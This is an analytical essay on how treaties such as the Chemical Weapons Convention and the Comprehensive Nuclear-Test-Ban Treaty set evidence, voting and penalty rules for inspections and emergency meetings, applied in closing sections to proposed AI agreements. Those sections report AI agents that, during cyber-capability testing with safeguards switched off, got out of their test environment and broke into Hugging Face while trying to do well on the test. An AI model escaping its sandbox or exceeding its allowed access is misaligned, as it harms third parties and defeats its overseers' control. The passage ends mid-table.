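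An inspection then needs 30 votes in favour from the council's 51 members. This is an approval vote, like the Security Council's votes on its agenda. Any 22 members can block an inspection by voting no, abstaining or staying away, because only 29 possible votes in favour would remain. Under the text, the requesting state and the accused state may speak but not vote. If both sit on the council, 20 of the other 49 members are enough to block. Excluding the two states therefore makes an inspection harder to obtain under the CTBT and easier under the CWC.

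| | CWC challenge inspection | CTBT on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the request | "All appropriate information" about the suspected breach | All data relied on, from the shared network or national technical means |
| Explanation from the accused state | Encouraged before a request | Sought at once, due within 72 hours |
| Council's deadline | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Vote | 31 of 41 to stop | 30 of 51 to approve |
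| Fewest members who can block | 31, by voting against | 22, by withholding support |
| Fewest members who can save the request | 11, by not voting against | 30, by voting in favour |

CTBT inspectors report within 25 days of starting work, and the inspection continues unless a majority of the council, 26 members, votes to end it. But if they want to drill for radioactive samples, they need 26 votes in favour. Drafters can thus use both kinds of vote in one treaty and require approval only for the most intrusive steps.

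### Which mistake each vote favours

Suppose that 14 members of a 41-member council find a request well founded, 12 find it abusive, and 15 abstain to avoid offending either side. Under the CWC's rule the inspection goes ahead, because blocking it takes 31 votes and only 12 members oppose it. If the same council needed three fifths of its members in favour, as the CTBT roughly does, the request would fail with 14 of the 25 votes it needed. The results differ because abstentions help the request under the first rule and hurt it under the second.

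Requiring a vote to stop an inspection therefore leads to more needless inspections but fewer missed violations than requiring a vote to approve one. Both treaties deal with terrible weapons, so the harm from a missed violation doesn't obviously explain why their rules differ, but the burden of an inspection might. A challenge inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless the accused state agrees to more, while a CTBT inspection can last 130 days. It is reasonable to require more support for the longer inspection.

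The CTBT's negotiators argued for a long time over this choice, which they called "red light" versus "green light". Supporters of the red light wanted an inspection to proceed automatically unless the council voted against it within a fixed period. Supporters of the green light wanted the council to vote in favour first, some of them by a two-thirds majority. On a council of 51, a simple majority is 26 and two thirds is 34, so the agreed figure of 30 is halfway between them. The green-light side won on the principle, and the compromise was over the size of the majority. *Article IV* credits this compromise with allowing negotiators to conclude the treaty, so states that preferred the red light may have had to choose between a weaker filter and no treaty.

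Neither treaty specifies how convincing the evidence must be. Under the CWC this gap favours the requesting state, because its opponents must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly out of scope. Under the CTBT each council member can set its own standard and withhold support until the evidence meets it. Chalmers and Wingo (2024) report in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that the US National Academy of Sciences conceded the council might demand so much evidence that no inspection ever takes place.

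### Why nobody asked for a challenge inspection

The CWC came into force in April 1997. In its first five years no member requested a challenge inspection, although the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention and Cuba accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law student's article written after the 2018 air strikes on Syria, still treats the first request as a future event. The OPCW had carried out 6,600 routine inspections by October 2017.

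States also handled later suspicions by other means. After a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England in 2018, the United Kingdom questioned Russia through diplomatic channels, and then it and other states imposed sanctions and expelled Russian diplomats.

Tucker gives three considerations that weigh on a government thinking of requesting an inspection: politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. Governments are also deterred because an inspection is likely to be inconclusive. The accused state can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country, and inspectors may not search private cars leaving the site. Tucker thought they were unlikely to find a "smoking gun", though they might find a pattern of anomalies. A government that uses its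 best intelligence and gets an inconclusive report may be worse off than if it had made no request.

States can also resolve smaller doubts privately. In 2003, the United Kingdom told other members that it had privately raised gaps in their declarations. Some states invited British officials to visit a site, and others corrected their declarations. Resolving doubts this way may partly explain the lack of challenge inspections.

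Fear of inspection may also have deterred some violations, leaving less to inspect. This can't be confirmed from the record, and the chemical attacks in Syria are evidence that any deterrent effect was at best incomplete.

The council never had a request to vote on in this period, so the stop vote itself can't explain why states made none. Governments held back before any vote, so changing the voting rule would probably not have produced more requests. The weak filter did not lead to abusive requests either. But this finding may not apply to meetings, because a state that calls a meeting has much less to fear from a rival doing the same.

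#### The case for a request in Syria

On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma. A week later the United States, France and the United Kingdom fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. They knew the location of the Barzah research centre, at which they aimed 76 missiles, and could have put its coordinates in a request. By Greengarden's count, 11 members of the council were enough to stop it from blocking a request, and at least 12 states had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the strikes.

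The argument about votes is fairly good, though the margin is thin. The argument from the missiles is weaker because coordinates only give a building's location. The requesting state also has to explain why it is suspicious of what is inside, and that explanation could expose an informant.

Inspectors had been to Barzah under a separate council decision, and their two most recent visits had found nothing inconsistent with the convention. Greengarden replies that Syria had more than five weeks between the first notice and the first visit, long enough to move or hide evidence. Under the rules for a challenge inspection, that gap would be five days, made up of 12 hours' notice and 108 hours before access.

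Five days is still long enough to empty a storeroom. Chlorine is also used legitimately to make medicines, so inspectors who found some would have had to establish what it was for. Greengarden concedes that Syria might have refused to cooperate. Refusal would have openly breached the convention and might have persuaded some undecided governments, but it would not have revealed what was in the building.

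The CTBT's approval vote has never been used because the treaty is not in force. Its preparatory commission has rehearsed inspections in the field, but states may not yet use the monitoring data to verify compliance. Any comparison of the two votes therefore relies on their design, because there is almost no evidence of how governments would behave under either.

### Objections to evidence requirements

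#### They favour states with good intelligence

During the CTBT negotiations, some states wanted to exclude information from advanced satellites and sensors from inspection requests. They argued that the few countries with this technology would use it in a discriminatory way. The United States insisted on allowing the information, and the treaty permits it.

The shared monitoring network reduces the inequality. It is planned to have 337 facilities recording seismic waves, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive material. Every party can get all the data, raw and analysed. The data centre offers technical help to states with few specialists, but does not judge who broke the treaty. A small state can therefore support a request without a satellite if the network detected the event. Chalmers and Wingo cite a US estimate that a state would have to keep an underground test below the equivalent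 of 100 tons of conventional explosive to be 90 per cent confident of evading the seismic stations.

Few dangers can be measured from another continent. A secret chemical weapons plant, for example, produces no seismic signal, so a small state that suspects one exists depends on the Chemical Weapons Convention's looser requirement for "appropriate information".

#### They expose sources

The 2002 workshop discussed a hypothetical case in which US officials suspect a factory complex abroad. A doctor has met a worker who said that a plant there made poison gas. US intelligence has intercepted a phone call in which two managers discussed a shortage of chemicals, and infrared images show unusual activity at night. If the United States disclosed all of this, the managers would stop using the phone and the police would look for the worker.

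In the scenario, the American request lists the suspected breaches but none of this intelligence, and it still meets the convention's requirements. This suggests that at least some specialists read "all appropriate information" loosely. The requesting state's observer can give the inspectors further information in confidence, so they may know more than the council that let the inspection proceed.

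This works under a stop vote because the requesting state doesn't have to persuade many members, but under the CTBT it needs 30 votes. Chalmers and Wingo point out that other governments may not understand or trust evidence from national technical means even if they can see it. A requesting state could show its evidence to a few trusted governments, but this would favour states with many allies. It could also let an independent official examine the evidence in private, but the official might not be able to tell whether it was fabricated.

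#### They cost time

The CTBT's technical experts listed traces of a nuclear explosion that don't last, including aftershocks, radioactive xenon and argon, and equipment that people could quickly remove or alter. Some negotiators therefore feared that compulsory consultation would delay inspectors until there was little left to find. Others, including Israel, India and Pakistan, wanted the accused state to give its account before the council considered an inspection request.

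Under the treaty, the council deliberates while the accused state prepares its explanation and staff get the inspection team ready, so that inspectors can arrive within six days of the request. If the council refuses the inspection, the staff will have prepared for nothing.

A similar dispute over the CWC remains open. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust every form of consultation before it requests a challenge inspection. The European Union replies that negotiators deliberately weakened the text from "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible". The EU has the better argument, because the same sentence begins by preserving each member's right to request an inspection. But a council member who wanted to call a request abusive could still cite the lack of consultation.

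#### They fail when the accused holds the evidence

A government that controls the site, the staff and the records can leave its accuser with only fragments of evidence. Drafters could accept unexplained anomalies as sufficient evidence, or let the council count silence against the accused state. The CTBT's 72-hour deadline for a reply partly achieves the second. *Article IV* notes that if a state delays its answer, the council may approve an inspection that a prompt answer would have made unnecessary. This threat is weak if the accused state can rely on 22 council members to withhold their support whatever it says.

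A neutral laboratory can sometimes provide the missing evidence. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned, then treated in Germany, out of the Russian government's reach. The OPCW confirmed that the poison was a Novichok nerve agent, and 45 states then formally asked Russia for an explanation. In 2023 Germany asked Russia whether it had used riot-control agents in combat in Ukraine. The OPCW had drawn no conclusion on that question, and only six other states joined the request.

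Chalmers and Wingo think the OPCW's finding may explain why so many more states supported the first request. It may also have been easier to ask about Navalny, because that request didn't directly accuse Russia of using a chemical weapon. The evidence did not produce an answer from Russia, which called the suspicions "far-fetched" and sent back questions of its own.

### A lighter standard for meetings

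Both treaties already make a meeting easier to obtain than an inspection. Under the CWC, a member with a doubt about another state can ask the Executive Council to get an explanation, which that state must provide within 10 days. If the member is still dissatisfied after a further round of explanation, it can request a special session of the council. It can also request a special session of all members if the doubt lasts more than 60 days or seems urgent. The CTBT allows 48 hours for an explanation and also lets a dissatisfied state request a council meeting. None of these meeting requests has to include the details required in an inspection request.

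The rule for when to convene supports requiring less evidence for a meeting than for an inspection. A needless meeting does less harm than a needless inspection, so a smaller chance of a real emergency justifies a meeting. A caller might have enough evidence for a meeting but not for an inspection, and could use the meeting to find out more.

Cuba's 1997 complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention is an example of members examining a weak and possibly political allegation in public view without condemning anyone. After an insect pest appeared in its crops, Cuba alleged that an American aircraft had released the insects, and requested a meeting. Its evidence was a pilot's sighting of a substance coming from the aircraft and the timing of the outbreak. The United States answered that its pilot had released smoke as a signal, and provided documents to show that the tanks held fuel. Eighty-one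 parties attended. The process reached no definite conclusion, but only North Korea found a violation, and Cuba took the matter no further. Chalmers and Wingo suspect that the complaint was as much a political gesture as a real question.

The same procedure worked less well in 2022, when Russia brought its allegations about laboratories in Ukraine. It submitted 23 working papers, 13 of which repeated its first questions in new versions, and 184 pages of scanned documents. The United States had already complained that some of Russia's documents were too blurred to read. A small delegation can't check that much material, and may accept a forgery or doubt a genuine document. Chalmers and Wingo warn that the CTBT has a similar weakness, since its council can penalise frivolous requests for inspections but not frivolous requests for clarification.

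Drafters could require a government calling an emergency meeting to submit a short form stating what happened, when and where, which provision it concerns, how the government knows, and what it wants the meeting to do. An official would check only that the form was complete, and members would judge the evidence at the meeting. A limit of, say, ten pages would keep governments from submitting too many documents. If the form required a choice between sources such as "our own samples" and "a newspaper report", other governments would also have a specific claim to check afterwards.

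Chalmers and Wingo are wary of strict rules on what information states may submit, because such rules could also exclude new ways of resolving doubts. A page limit avoids most of this problem, but a complicated emergency might not fit into ten pages. A dishonest government can fill in a short form as easily as an honest one, so the form would do more to prevent confusion than to stop bad-faith requests.

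## Making the requesting state bear costs

A short form won't stop most bad-faith requests, but drafters can also try to make them expensive.

In the river treaty, the council could charge a fee to every state that calls a meeting. Alternatively, it could make calls free and penalize a state only if members found that it had abused the right. It could also limit each state to, say, two calls a year, so that each call uses up one the state may need later. Even without these rules, a state damages its reputation if other governments conclude that it wasted their time.

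### When a cost deters the right callers

Economists call the idea behind such rules costly signalling. A manufacturer that offers a ten-year guarantee will face few claims if its machines are good and many if they are bad, so buyers can learn something from the offer. If the guarantee cost both kinds of manufacturer the same small amount, both would offer it and buyers would learn nothing.

A cost screens requests for meetings only if it deters insincere callers more than sincere ones. It may do so because insincere callers are more likely to incur it, as with a penalty for abuse, or because they have less to gain from the meeting, even if everyone pays the same fee.

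Suppose a meeting about a real emergency is worth 100 to the caller, and the platform a meeting provides is worth 10 whether or not the emergency is real. Filing a request lowers the caller's payoff by 2, and the penalty for abuse lowers it by 40. Members find abuse in 50 per cent of insincere calls and, by mistake, in 5 per cent of sincere ones.

An insincere caller gains 10 and expects to lose 2 + 0.5 × 40 = 22, so it does not call a meeting. A sincere caller that is 30 per cent sure there is an emergency expects to gain 0.3 × 100 + 10 = 40 and to lose 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 4, so it calls one.

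Partisan judges may reverse these rates, finding abuse in only 5 per cent of their allies' insincere calls and in 50 per cent of their opponents' sincere ones.

| Caller | Judges | Expected gain | Expected cost | Calls a meeting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insincere | Fair | 10 | 22 | No |
| Sincere, 30% sure | Fair | 40 | 4 | Yes |
| Insincere ally of the judges | Partisan | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Sincere opponent of the judges, 10% sure | Partisan | 20 | 22 | No |

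How well the penalty works depends on who judges the call. An opponent who is 30 per cent sure would still call, but not one who is less than 12 per cent sure. Under the rule for when to convene, even a 2 per cent chance can justify a meeting, so the partisan penalty would suppress many calls worth making. A larger penalty makes this worse. If it doubled to 80, the sincere opponent would have to be more than 32 per cent sure to call, while the insincere ally would expect to lose only 6 and would still call.

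A flat fee can be charged without anyone judging whether a request is sincere. If every caller paid a total of 12, an insincere caller who valued the platform at less than 12 would stay away, while a sincere caller who was 30 per cent sure of an emergency and expected to gain 40 would go ahead. But a government that valued the platform at 50 would also pay, and a fee high enough to deter it would deter the sincere caller too.

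Any cost also has to apply to failed requests, because the requesting state may still get a platform. In 2019, for example, Russia spoke for about 19 minutes around a vote it lost.

Damage to a state's reputation can penalize misuse without a treaty clause, but each government decides how harshly to judge the requesting state, and governments judge their allies as leniently as a partisan council would. A state that others already distrust has little reputation left to lose, while a small state that depends on goodwill may suffer badly from one honest mistake. Fear of retaliation, which deters some governments from requesting chemical weapons inspections, is also a poor way to screen out insincere requests, because it most deters states with secrets to protect, whether or not their suspicions are sincere.

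### What the two weapons treaties provide

The CWC obliges members to refrain from "unfounded" inspection requests and to take care to avoid abuse. After a challenge inspection, the Executive Council reviews the inspectors' final report. Paragraph 22 of *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* requires it to consider whether anyone broke the convention, whether the request was within the convention's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right. If there was abuse, the council "shall examine whether the requesting State Party should bear any of the financial implications" under paragraph 23. It may decide to charge the state only part of the cost, or nothing.

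This review depends on a final report, so the financial clause does not seem to cover a request that the council stops in advance, on which the convention provides for no further action. A request that goes ahead therefore exposes the requesting state to financial risk, but one so plainly abusive that 31 of the 41 members vote against it may not.

The cost of an inspection could affect other members. In the fictional case at Tucker's 2002 workshop, the inspection needed about 30 inspectors, and the organisation had no separate money for it except an account for analysing samples, so it would have had to cut back on routine inspections of chemical plants. Repayment by an abusive requester would help to restore those inspections, but only later.

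The CTBT has a stronger clause. Paragraph 67 of its Article IV, in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), applies if the Executive Council refuses an inspection because the request is frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for the same reasons. The council must then decide whether to take measures, which include:

- requiring the requesting state to pay for any preparations by the treaty's staff;
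- suspending its right to request inspections for a period that the council chooses;
- suspending its right to serve on the Executive Council for a period.

According to the US analysis *Article IV*, the council can impose these penalties without the approval of the conference of all parties. The CWC gives the requesting and inspected states the right to take part in the council's review, but Article IX doesn't specify whether they may vote.

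A request does not incur a penalty just because it fails to get 30 votes. Members can withhold support for many reasons, so the council would presumably have to establish that it refused the inspection because of abuse. The CTBT also forbids "unfounded" requests, but paragraph 67 mentions only frivolous or abusive ones, so a government that misreads a seismic signal in good faith has some protection.

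If the council finds that a request was abusive only after a CTBT inspection is complete, paragraph 67 no longer applies. The council must instead use the treaty's general compliance article, which normally means making a recommendation to the conference. The CTBT council can thus penalize a state more easily for a request it stopped than for one it allowed to proceed, while under the CWC the opposite seems true. Drafters of a new agreement could avoid both gaps by providing the same penalties whether abuse is found before or after an inspection or meeting.

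The CTBT also imposes small charges on honest requesters. A state that sends an observer pays for the observer's stay in the inspected country, and a state that wants data beyond the standard products pays to have the data prepared and sent. These charges probably deter few governments, but the data charge falls on states that are still trying to find out whether they have a case.

#### Has anyone paid?

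The CTBT is not in force, so no state can have been penalised under it. The CWC's financial clause can be applied only when there is a challenge inspection to review, and none had yet taken place when the Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to "establish a precedent for challenge inspections".

The lack of requests can't show whether the threat of a penalty deters abuse, because governments had other reasons to hold back, such as the need to protect their intelligence sources. They would also have had some reason to doubt that council members would judge a request fairly. In January 2002 John Bolton, the US official responsible for arms control, complained that some members portrayed challenge inspections as "tantamount to an abuse of political power" (quoted by Tucker). Bolton was arguing for inspections and may have overstated his opponents' view, but a council member who held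 it would probably judge almost any request abusive.

### Inspection quotas in Europe

A quota burdens the requester only if each request uses up the requester's own allowance. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, worked this way. Each side could carry out only 18 inspections a year, so its officials had a reason to choose them carefully. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* reports that by October of the treaty's second year, the United States had used 14 and Russia 12.

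The Vienna Document has a passive quota, which limits how many inspections a state must accept. Each state must accept at least three a year (Shakirov, 2019, *The Future of the Vienna Document*). It must also accept evaluation visits to check the information it has supplied about its forces, between one and fifteen depending on how many military units it has.

A state that inspects Russia under this rule uses up an inspection that any of the other members might have wanted. Those other states bear most of the burden, so the quota encourages governments to hurry rather than choose carefully. The quota could also help a state avoid scrutiny. Three friendly governments could inspect an ally in January, find nothing, and leave no compulsory inspections for the rest of the year.

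#### Russia's quota in 2014

On 19 March 2014, the day after Russia signed a treaty to annex Crimea, a Russian defence official announced that the year's quota of Vienna Document inspections had been used up. Sergei Ryzhkov, who headed the centre responsible for inspections, said a forthcoming Ukrainian inspection would be the last that year, although more than nine months remained (Interfax's *Defense Ministry* (2014)).

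Friendly inspections are a real weakness in the design, but there is no good evidence that they used up the quota in 2014. Governments alarmed by events in Ukraine had an obvious reason to inspect Russia early that year, and Ukraine itself got the last place. By the end of October, 11 states, including Ukraine, had carried out five verification activities in Russia, according to OSCE figures that Shakirov cites, but these totals don't show who used the compulsory inspections or why.

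Over the same period, 27 states carried out 19 verification activities in Ukraine, nearly four times as many as in Russia. The Ukrainian government wanted foreign officers to see what was happening. A state that welcomes visitors can accept more than its quota, so the limit matters most when the state under suspicion wants no visitors. In early March, Ukraine invited a group of foreign officers to visit, but unidentified armed men kept them out of Crimea, which the government no longer controlled.

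#### Making passive quotas harder to exhaust

Several states can share one inspection. Von Arx (2012), in *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, reports that a majority of OSCE states welcomed the idea of multinational teams. In 2014, 11 states took part in only five visits to Russia, so some of those visits must have been shared. Sharing lets more governments see the evidence, but it doesn't let them look again later in the year.

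Von Arx also describes proposals to allow more inspections and evaluation visits. Some delegations saw these as a remedy for Russia's suspension of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. More inspections would make it harder for friendly states to use them all up, but would also increase the burden on the states being inspected.

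The conventional forces treaty varied its inspection quota with the need for checks. States had to accept more inspections of declared sites in the first 120 days, when others were verifying their initial weapons reports. The quota was lower for the next three years, but during that time states could inspect weapons reductions without a quota, and the inspected state could not refuse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis*. Drafters could adapt this by reserving one inspection for the second half of each year or by exempting unusual events from the quota. They could also count allies' inspections separately, but members would then have to agree on who is allied with whom.

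The CTBT has a related weakness, because no state has to accept two inspections at once. In principle, an ally of the suspected state could request an inspection of the wrong area to keep inspectors away from the right one for months. But the ally would need 30 votes, which would be difficult to get without wide support.

Some procedures don't need a quota. A Vienna Document request for an explanation of unusual military activity doesn't use up an inspection, yet states rarely made one. Von Arx counts two uses in the 1990s and three in the months before the Georgian war of August 2008, one by Georgia and two by Russia. The 2008 consultations resolved none of the concerns, so governments may have seen little point in asking.

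### Objections to fees and penalties

A flat fee burdens poor states most. A charge of $50,000 is negligible for a large government but might take up a small mission's travel budget. Setting the fee in proportion to each state's contribution to the organisation's budget would reduce this burden, but a rich state could then ask a poor ally to file the request at the lower rate. Members could require requesting states to declare who is paying, though a hidden payment would be hard to trace.

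Penalties can also deter states from calling a meeting when they are honestly unsure whether there is an emergency. Members could reduce this risk by penalising only callers who knew that their claim was false or hid evidence against it. In the river treaty, this rule would penalise the ministry that already had the laboratory report on the algae, but not the one that was still waiting for it.

It is hard to prove what a ministry knew. If requiring such proof reduced the chance of catching an insincere caller from 50 to 15 per cent, the caller's expected cost would fall from 22 to 8, and it would call the meeting. Raising the penalty to 60 would bring the expected cost to 11, just enough to deter it. The higher penalty is reasonable if the judges are fair but risky if they are partisan. If an agreement also fines states for failing to report, an uncertain government could risk a penalty whether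 or not it reports, so drafters should exempt compulsory reports from penalties for abuse.

The hardest objection to a fee is that a rich state will gladly pay it for a platform. Suspending the state's right to call meetings is more effective because it takes away the platform. If each insincere call is worth 10 to the state and the filing fee is 2, a suspension that prevents five such calls means the state loses a net 40, however rich it is. A state that calls meetings only in real emergencies loses less if none occurs during the suspension.

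If an emergency occurs while a state is suspended from calling meetings, the suspension could contribute to a missed alarm. Drafters could let another state call a meeting on the suspended state's behalf, which would protect sincere states that have allies but also help insincere ones. Suspension from a council has a narrower effect, because it is a serious loss only for a state that expects to sit there.

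Money penalties based on the body's own expenses are especially weak for meetings, because a meeting may need only a room and interpreters, while an inspection requires a team, equipment and travel. If the penalty in the worked example were 4 instead of 40, the insincere caller would expect to pay 4 in all for a platform worth 10. Copying the CWC's financial clause into a rule on emergency meetings would therefore achieve little.

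### Deposits, co-sponsors and repeat limits

A refundable deposit resembles a penalty, but the requesting state pays it in advance, so the body does not have to collect money from a government that refuses to pay. This helps with rich states that ignore their bills, but it hurts poor states that have little cash available, even if they later get the deposit back.

The effect of a deposit depends largely on when the body returns it. It could return every deposit unless members vote to find abuse, which protects honest callers if the council is deadlocked. Or it could return the deposit only if the emergency proves real, which avoids any argument about motive. Suppose the body uses the second rule, the deposit is 20 and there is no other penalty. An insincere caller who knows there is no emergency would lose 22 in all to gain 10, so it stays away. A sincere caller who is 30 per cent sure loses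 the deposit 70 per cent of the time, so it expects to lose 16 for a gain of 40 and still calls. But a sincere caller who is less than 10 per cent sure stays away, and even a fair council would be charging governments for reasonable false alarms. For most emergencies, it would be wrong to keep those deposits.

A state that must find co-sponsors spends time and favours instead of money. Co-sponsors can check the evidence before anyone calls a meeting, and they have more reason to do so if they share any penalty. But the requirement favours states with many allies, and the search for signatures can delay an urgent meeting, as it may have done over Sri Lanka. Requiring only a few co-sponsors may also stop very few requests. Russia's four rejected requests to the Security Council each had the votes of at least two other members. If those members had also been willing to sign, a rule requiring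 two co-sponsors would have let all four through.

A limit on repeat requests is better suited to states that keep making the same claim. If the Security Council had barred a second request on the same subject within 30 days without new evidence, Russia could not have requested another meeting on the anniversary of NATO's bombing campaign three days after losing the first vote. The rule alone would not have stopped the three meetings on Ukraine's laboratories, which were spread over more than seven months.

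Limiting the total number of calls is riskier. In the river treaty, a limit of four calls a year would have blocked the downstream state's fifth call, the only one about a real leak. A yearly limit also makes states too cautious early in the year, when they want to save calls for later, and too willing to call in December, when unused calls are about to expire.

An agreement can combine these rules so that reaching a limit makes further calls harder but doesn't forbid them. For example, a state that has made two calls in a year could need a co-sponsor from outside its alliance for each further call. The downstream state could still have called the council about the leak if it had shown its samples to one such government and persuaded it to sign.

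## How the failures would arise in an AI agreement

The votes, quotas and penalties described so far all come from agreements on other subjects. No AI agreement in force between governments appears to have an emergency meeting trigger. The closest is a channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. Researchers have also drafted treaties with more detailed rules on inspections and disputes.

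### The US–China incident channel

Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). They did agree to hold talks on AI and, in the White House's words, "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". (SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.) The Chinese government published almost the same sentence with "AI" in place of "SI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither version defines an incident, gives a starting date or requires either government to report anything.

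Little more became public in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a gala in New York on 10 November that the US and China planned a channel to warn each other quickly of serious incidents (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). Shortly before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text would define an incident and "who sits at each end". The meeting on 19 November produced no public answer. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI the next day but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks mentioned this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders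 agree on human control of military SI*.

As announced, the US-China AI incident channel carries warnings but doesn't convene meetings. Each government decides which incidents at its own companies to report, and has a reason to treat embarrassing ones as below the reporting threshold. It may also not know about them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

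Experts differ on where that threshold might be. Triolo thought a likely case was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face would have fit Triolo's description but perhaps not Chan's.

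Political disputes can also close a channel. China and the United States announced their AI channel along with faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Their talks on avoiding accidents at sea stopped in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024 (UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*). A dispute unrelated to AI could likewise close an AI channel for 20 months.

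National AI safety institutes might be less exposed to such disputes because their staff are mostly technical. Triolo suggested that existing institutes could handle the notifications. However, no published arrangement appears to require them to tell one another about incidents.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a much more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its draft articles would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of California's reporting threshold. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as initial members, would govern the agreement.

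| Subject | Rule in the draft | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a concern | Any party may; the other must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within 5 days | Any right to a special session |
| Evidence for an inspection | "Credible information about dangerous AI activities" | A definition of "credible" and a list of what a request must contain |
| Vote on an inspection | "Approval by consensus of the Executive Council" | A deadline for the vote; a bar on the accused state voting |
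| Access | Within 24 hours of the council's call, at most 20 inspections a year in one party's territory | A reserve for emergencies late in the year |
| Abuse | The council reviews forceful "Protective Actions" after the event | A cost for abusive requests |

If a concern remains unresolved, the council may have its technical staff hold closed sessions, but no party can require one. The draft's only regular meetings of all parties are review conferences every three years.

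Scher and colleagues based their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their draft requires the council to approve each inspection unanimously. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 council members vote to block it, and the accused state can't vote. Under the draft, any council member can block an inspection, including the accused state if it sits on the council. China and the United States could therefore each block any inspection on their own territory. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, so it could delay a visit by rejecting them.

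Consensus at least makes it hard for friendly states to use up the 20 inspections. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to check on each other through their own intelligence services, and the draft gives both countries everything the technical staff collect, so the veto would matter less to them than it seems. A third country that suspected either of them would have much less information to rely on.

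The draft also lets a state act alone if it has "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The state may then take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. It may do so only as a last resort, and it must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. The stated rationale is that states would defend themselves regardless of any treaty, so it is better to write down the limits.

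Even so, an inspection would need the consent of both council members, while a state could carry out a strike on its own judgement. A false alarm could therefore lead to a strike, which is far more harmful than a wasted meeting. The council can penalise an unnecessary or disproportionate action, but its decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

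One clause handles urgency better by letting the Director-General immediately tighten the limits on computing and research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either member can veto it. This allows a quick response to weak evidence and limits how long a mistake can last.

An emergency clause might also cover dangers other than superintelligence. The preamble of another draft, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), attributes global security risks to either "uncontrolled artificial intelligence systems" or "human misuse". Melanie Sisson of Brookings similarly distinguishes between accidents during research and deliberate attacks in the case of the US–China channel. A clause limited to one of these causes would be hard to use, because the cause may still be unknown when the alarm is raised.

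### What is different about AI

Seismometers in other countries can detect a nuclear test, but most evidence about an AI incident is in records on a company's computers. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for an independent analysis. It limited their work to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although OpenAI's own report traces early signs back to May. OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep the assignment narrow and short. But a treaty body would also depend on the company for evidence, and could reach it only through a government.

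Rivals also gain more from an AI alarm than from a chemical weapons inspection. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the unreleased model that had driven most of the intrusion. If a treaty required such a stop whenever someone raised an alarm, a competitor could gain weeks by raising one. A leading company could use the same rule to hold back one that was catching up.

Both governments are open about their interest in the AI race. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that US laboratories needed to keep their lead, and the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Even an honest request for an emergency meeting from either country would therefore look like an attempt to slow down the other.

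A limit on computing also becomes outdated as training methods improve, whereas chlorine is as poisonous today as it was when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their proposed limit to become more capable, perhaps much more, before any such agreement takes effect. Changing the limit often would help, but it would give members more chances to argue for a limit that covers a rival's next model and spares their own. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even their three-year interval between reviews may be too long.

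Finally, the evidence itself may be dangerous or valuable. On 6 July OpenAI privately told a software maker about a flaw that its agents had found, so that the maker could fix it. If OpenAI had been required to explain the flaw to a meeting of governments first, their intelligence services could have exploited it before it was fixed. A closed session with a few technical experts would reduce this risk, but then most members would have to trust a summary. Triolo thinks the US–China channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

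### Who knew what about Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not intend this, and the agents were trying to do well in the test.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Everyone else |
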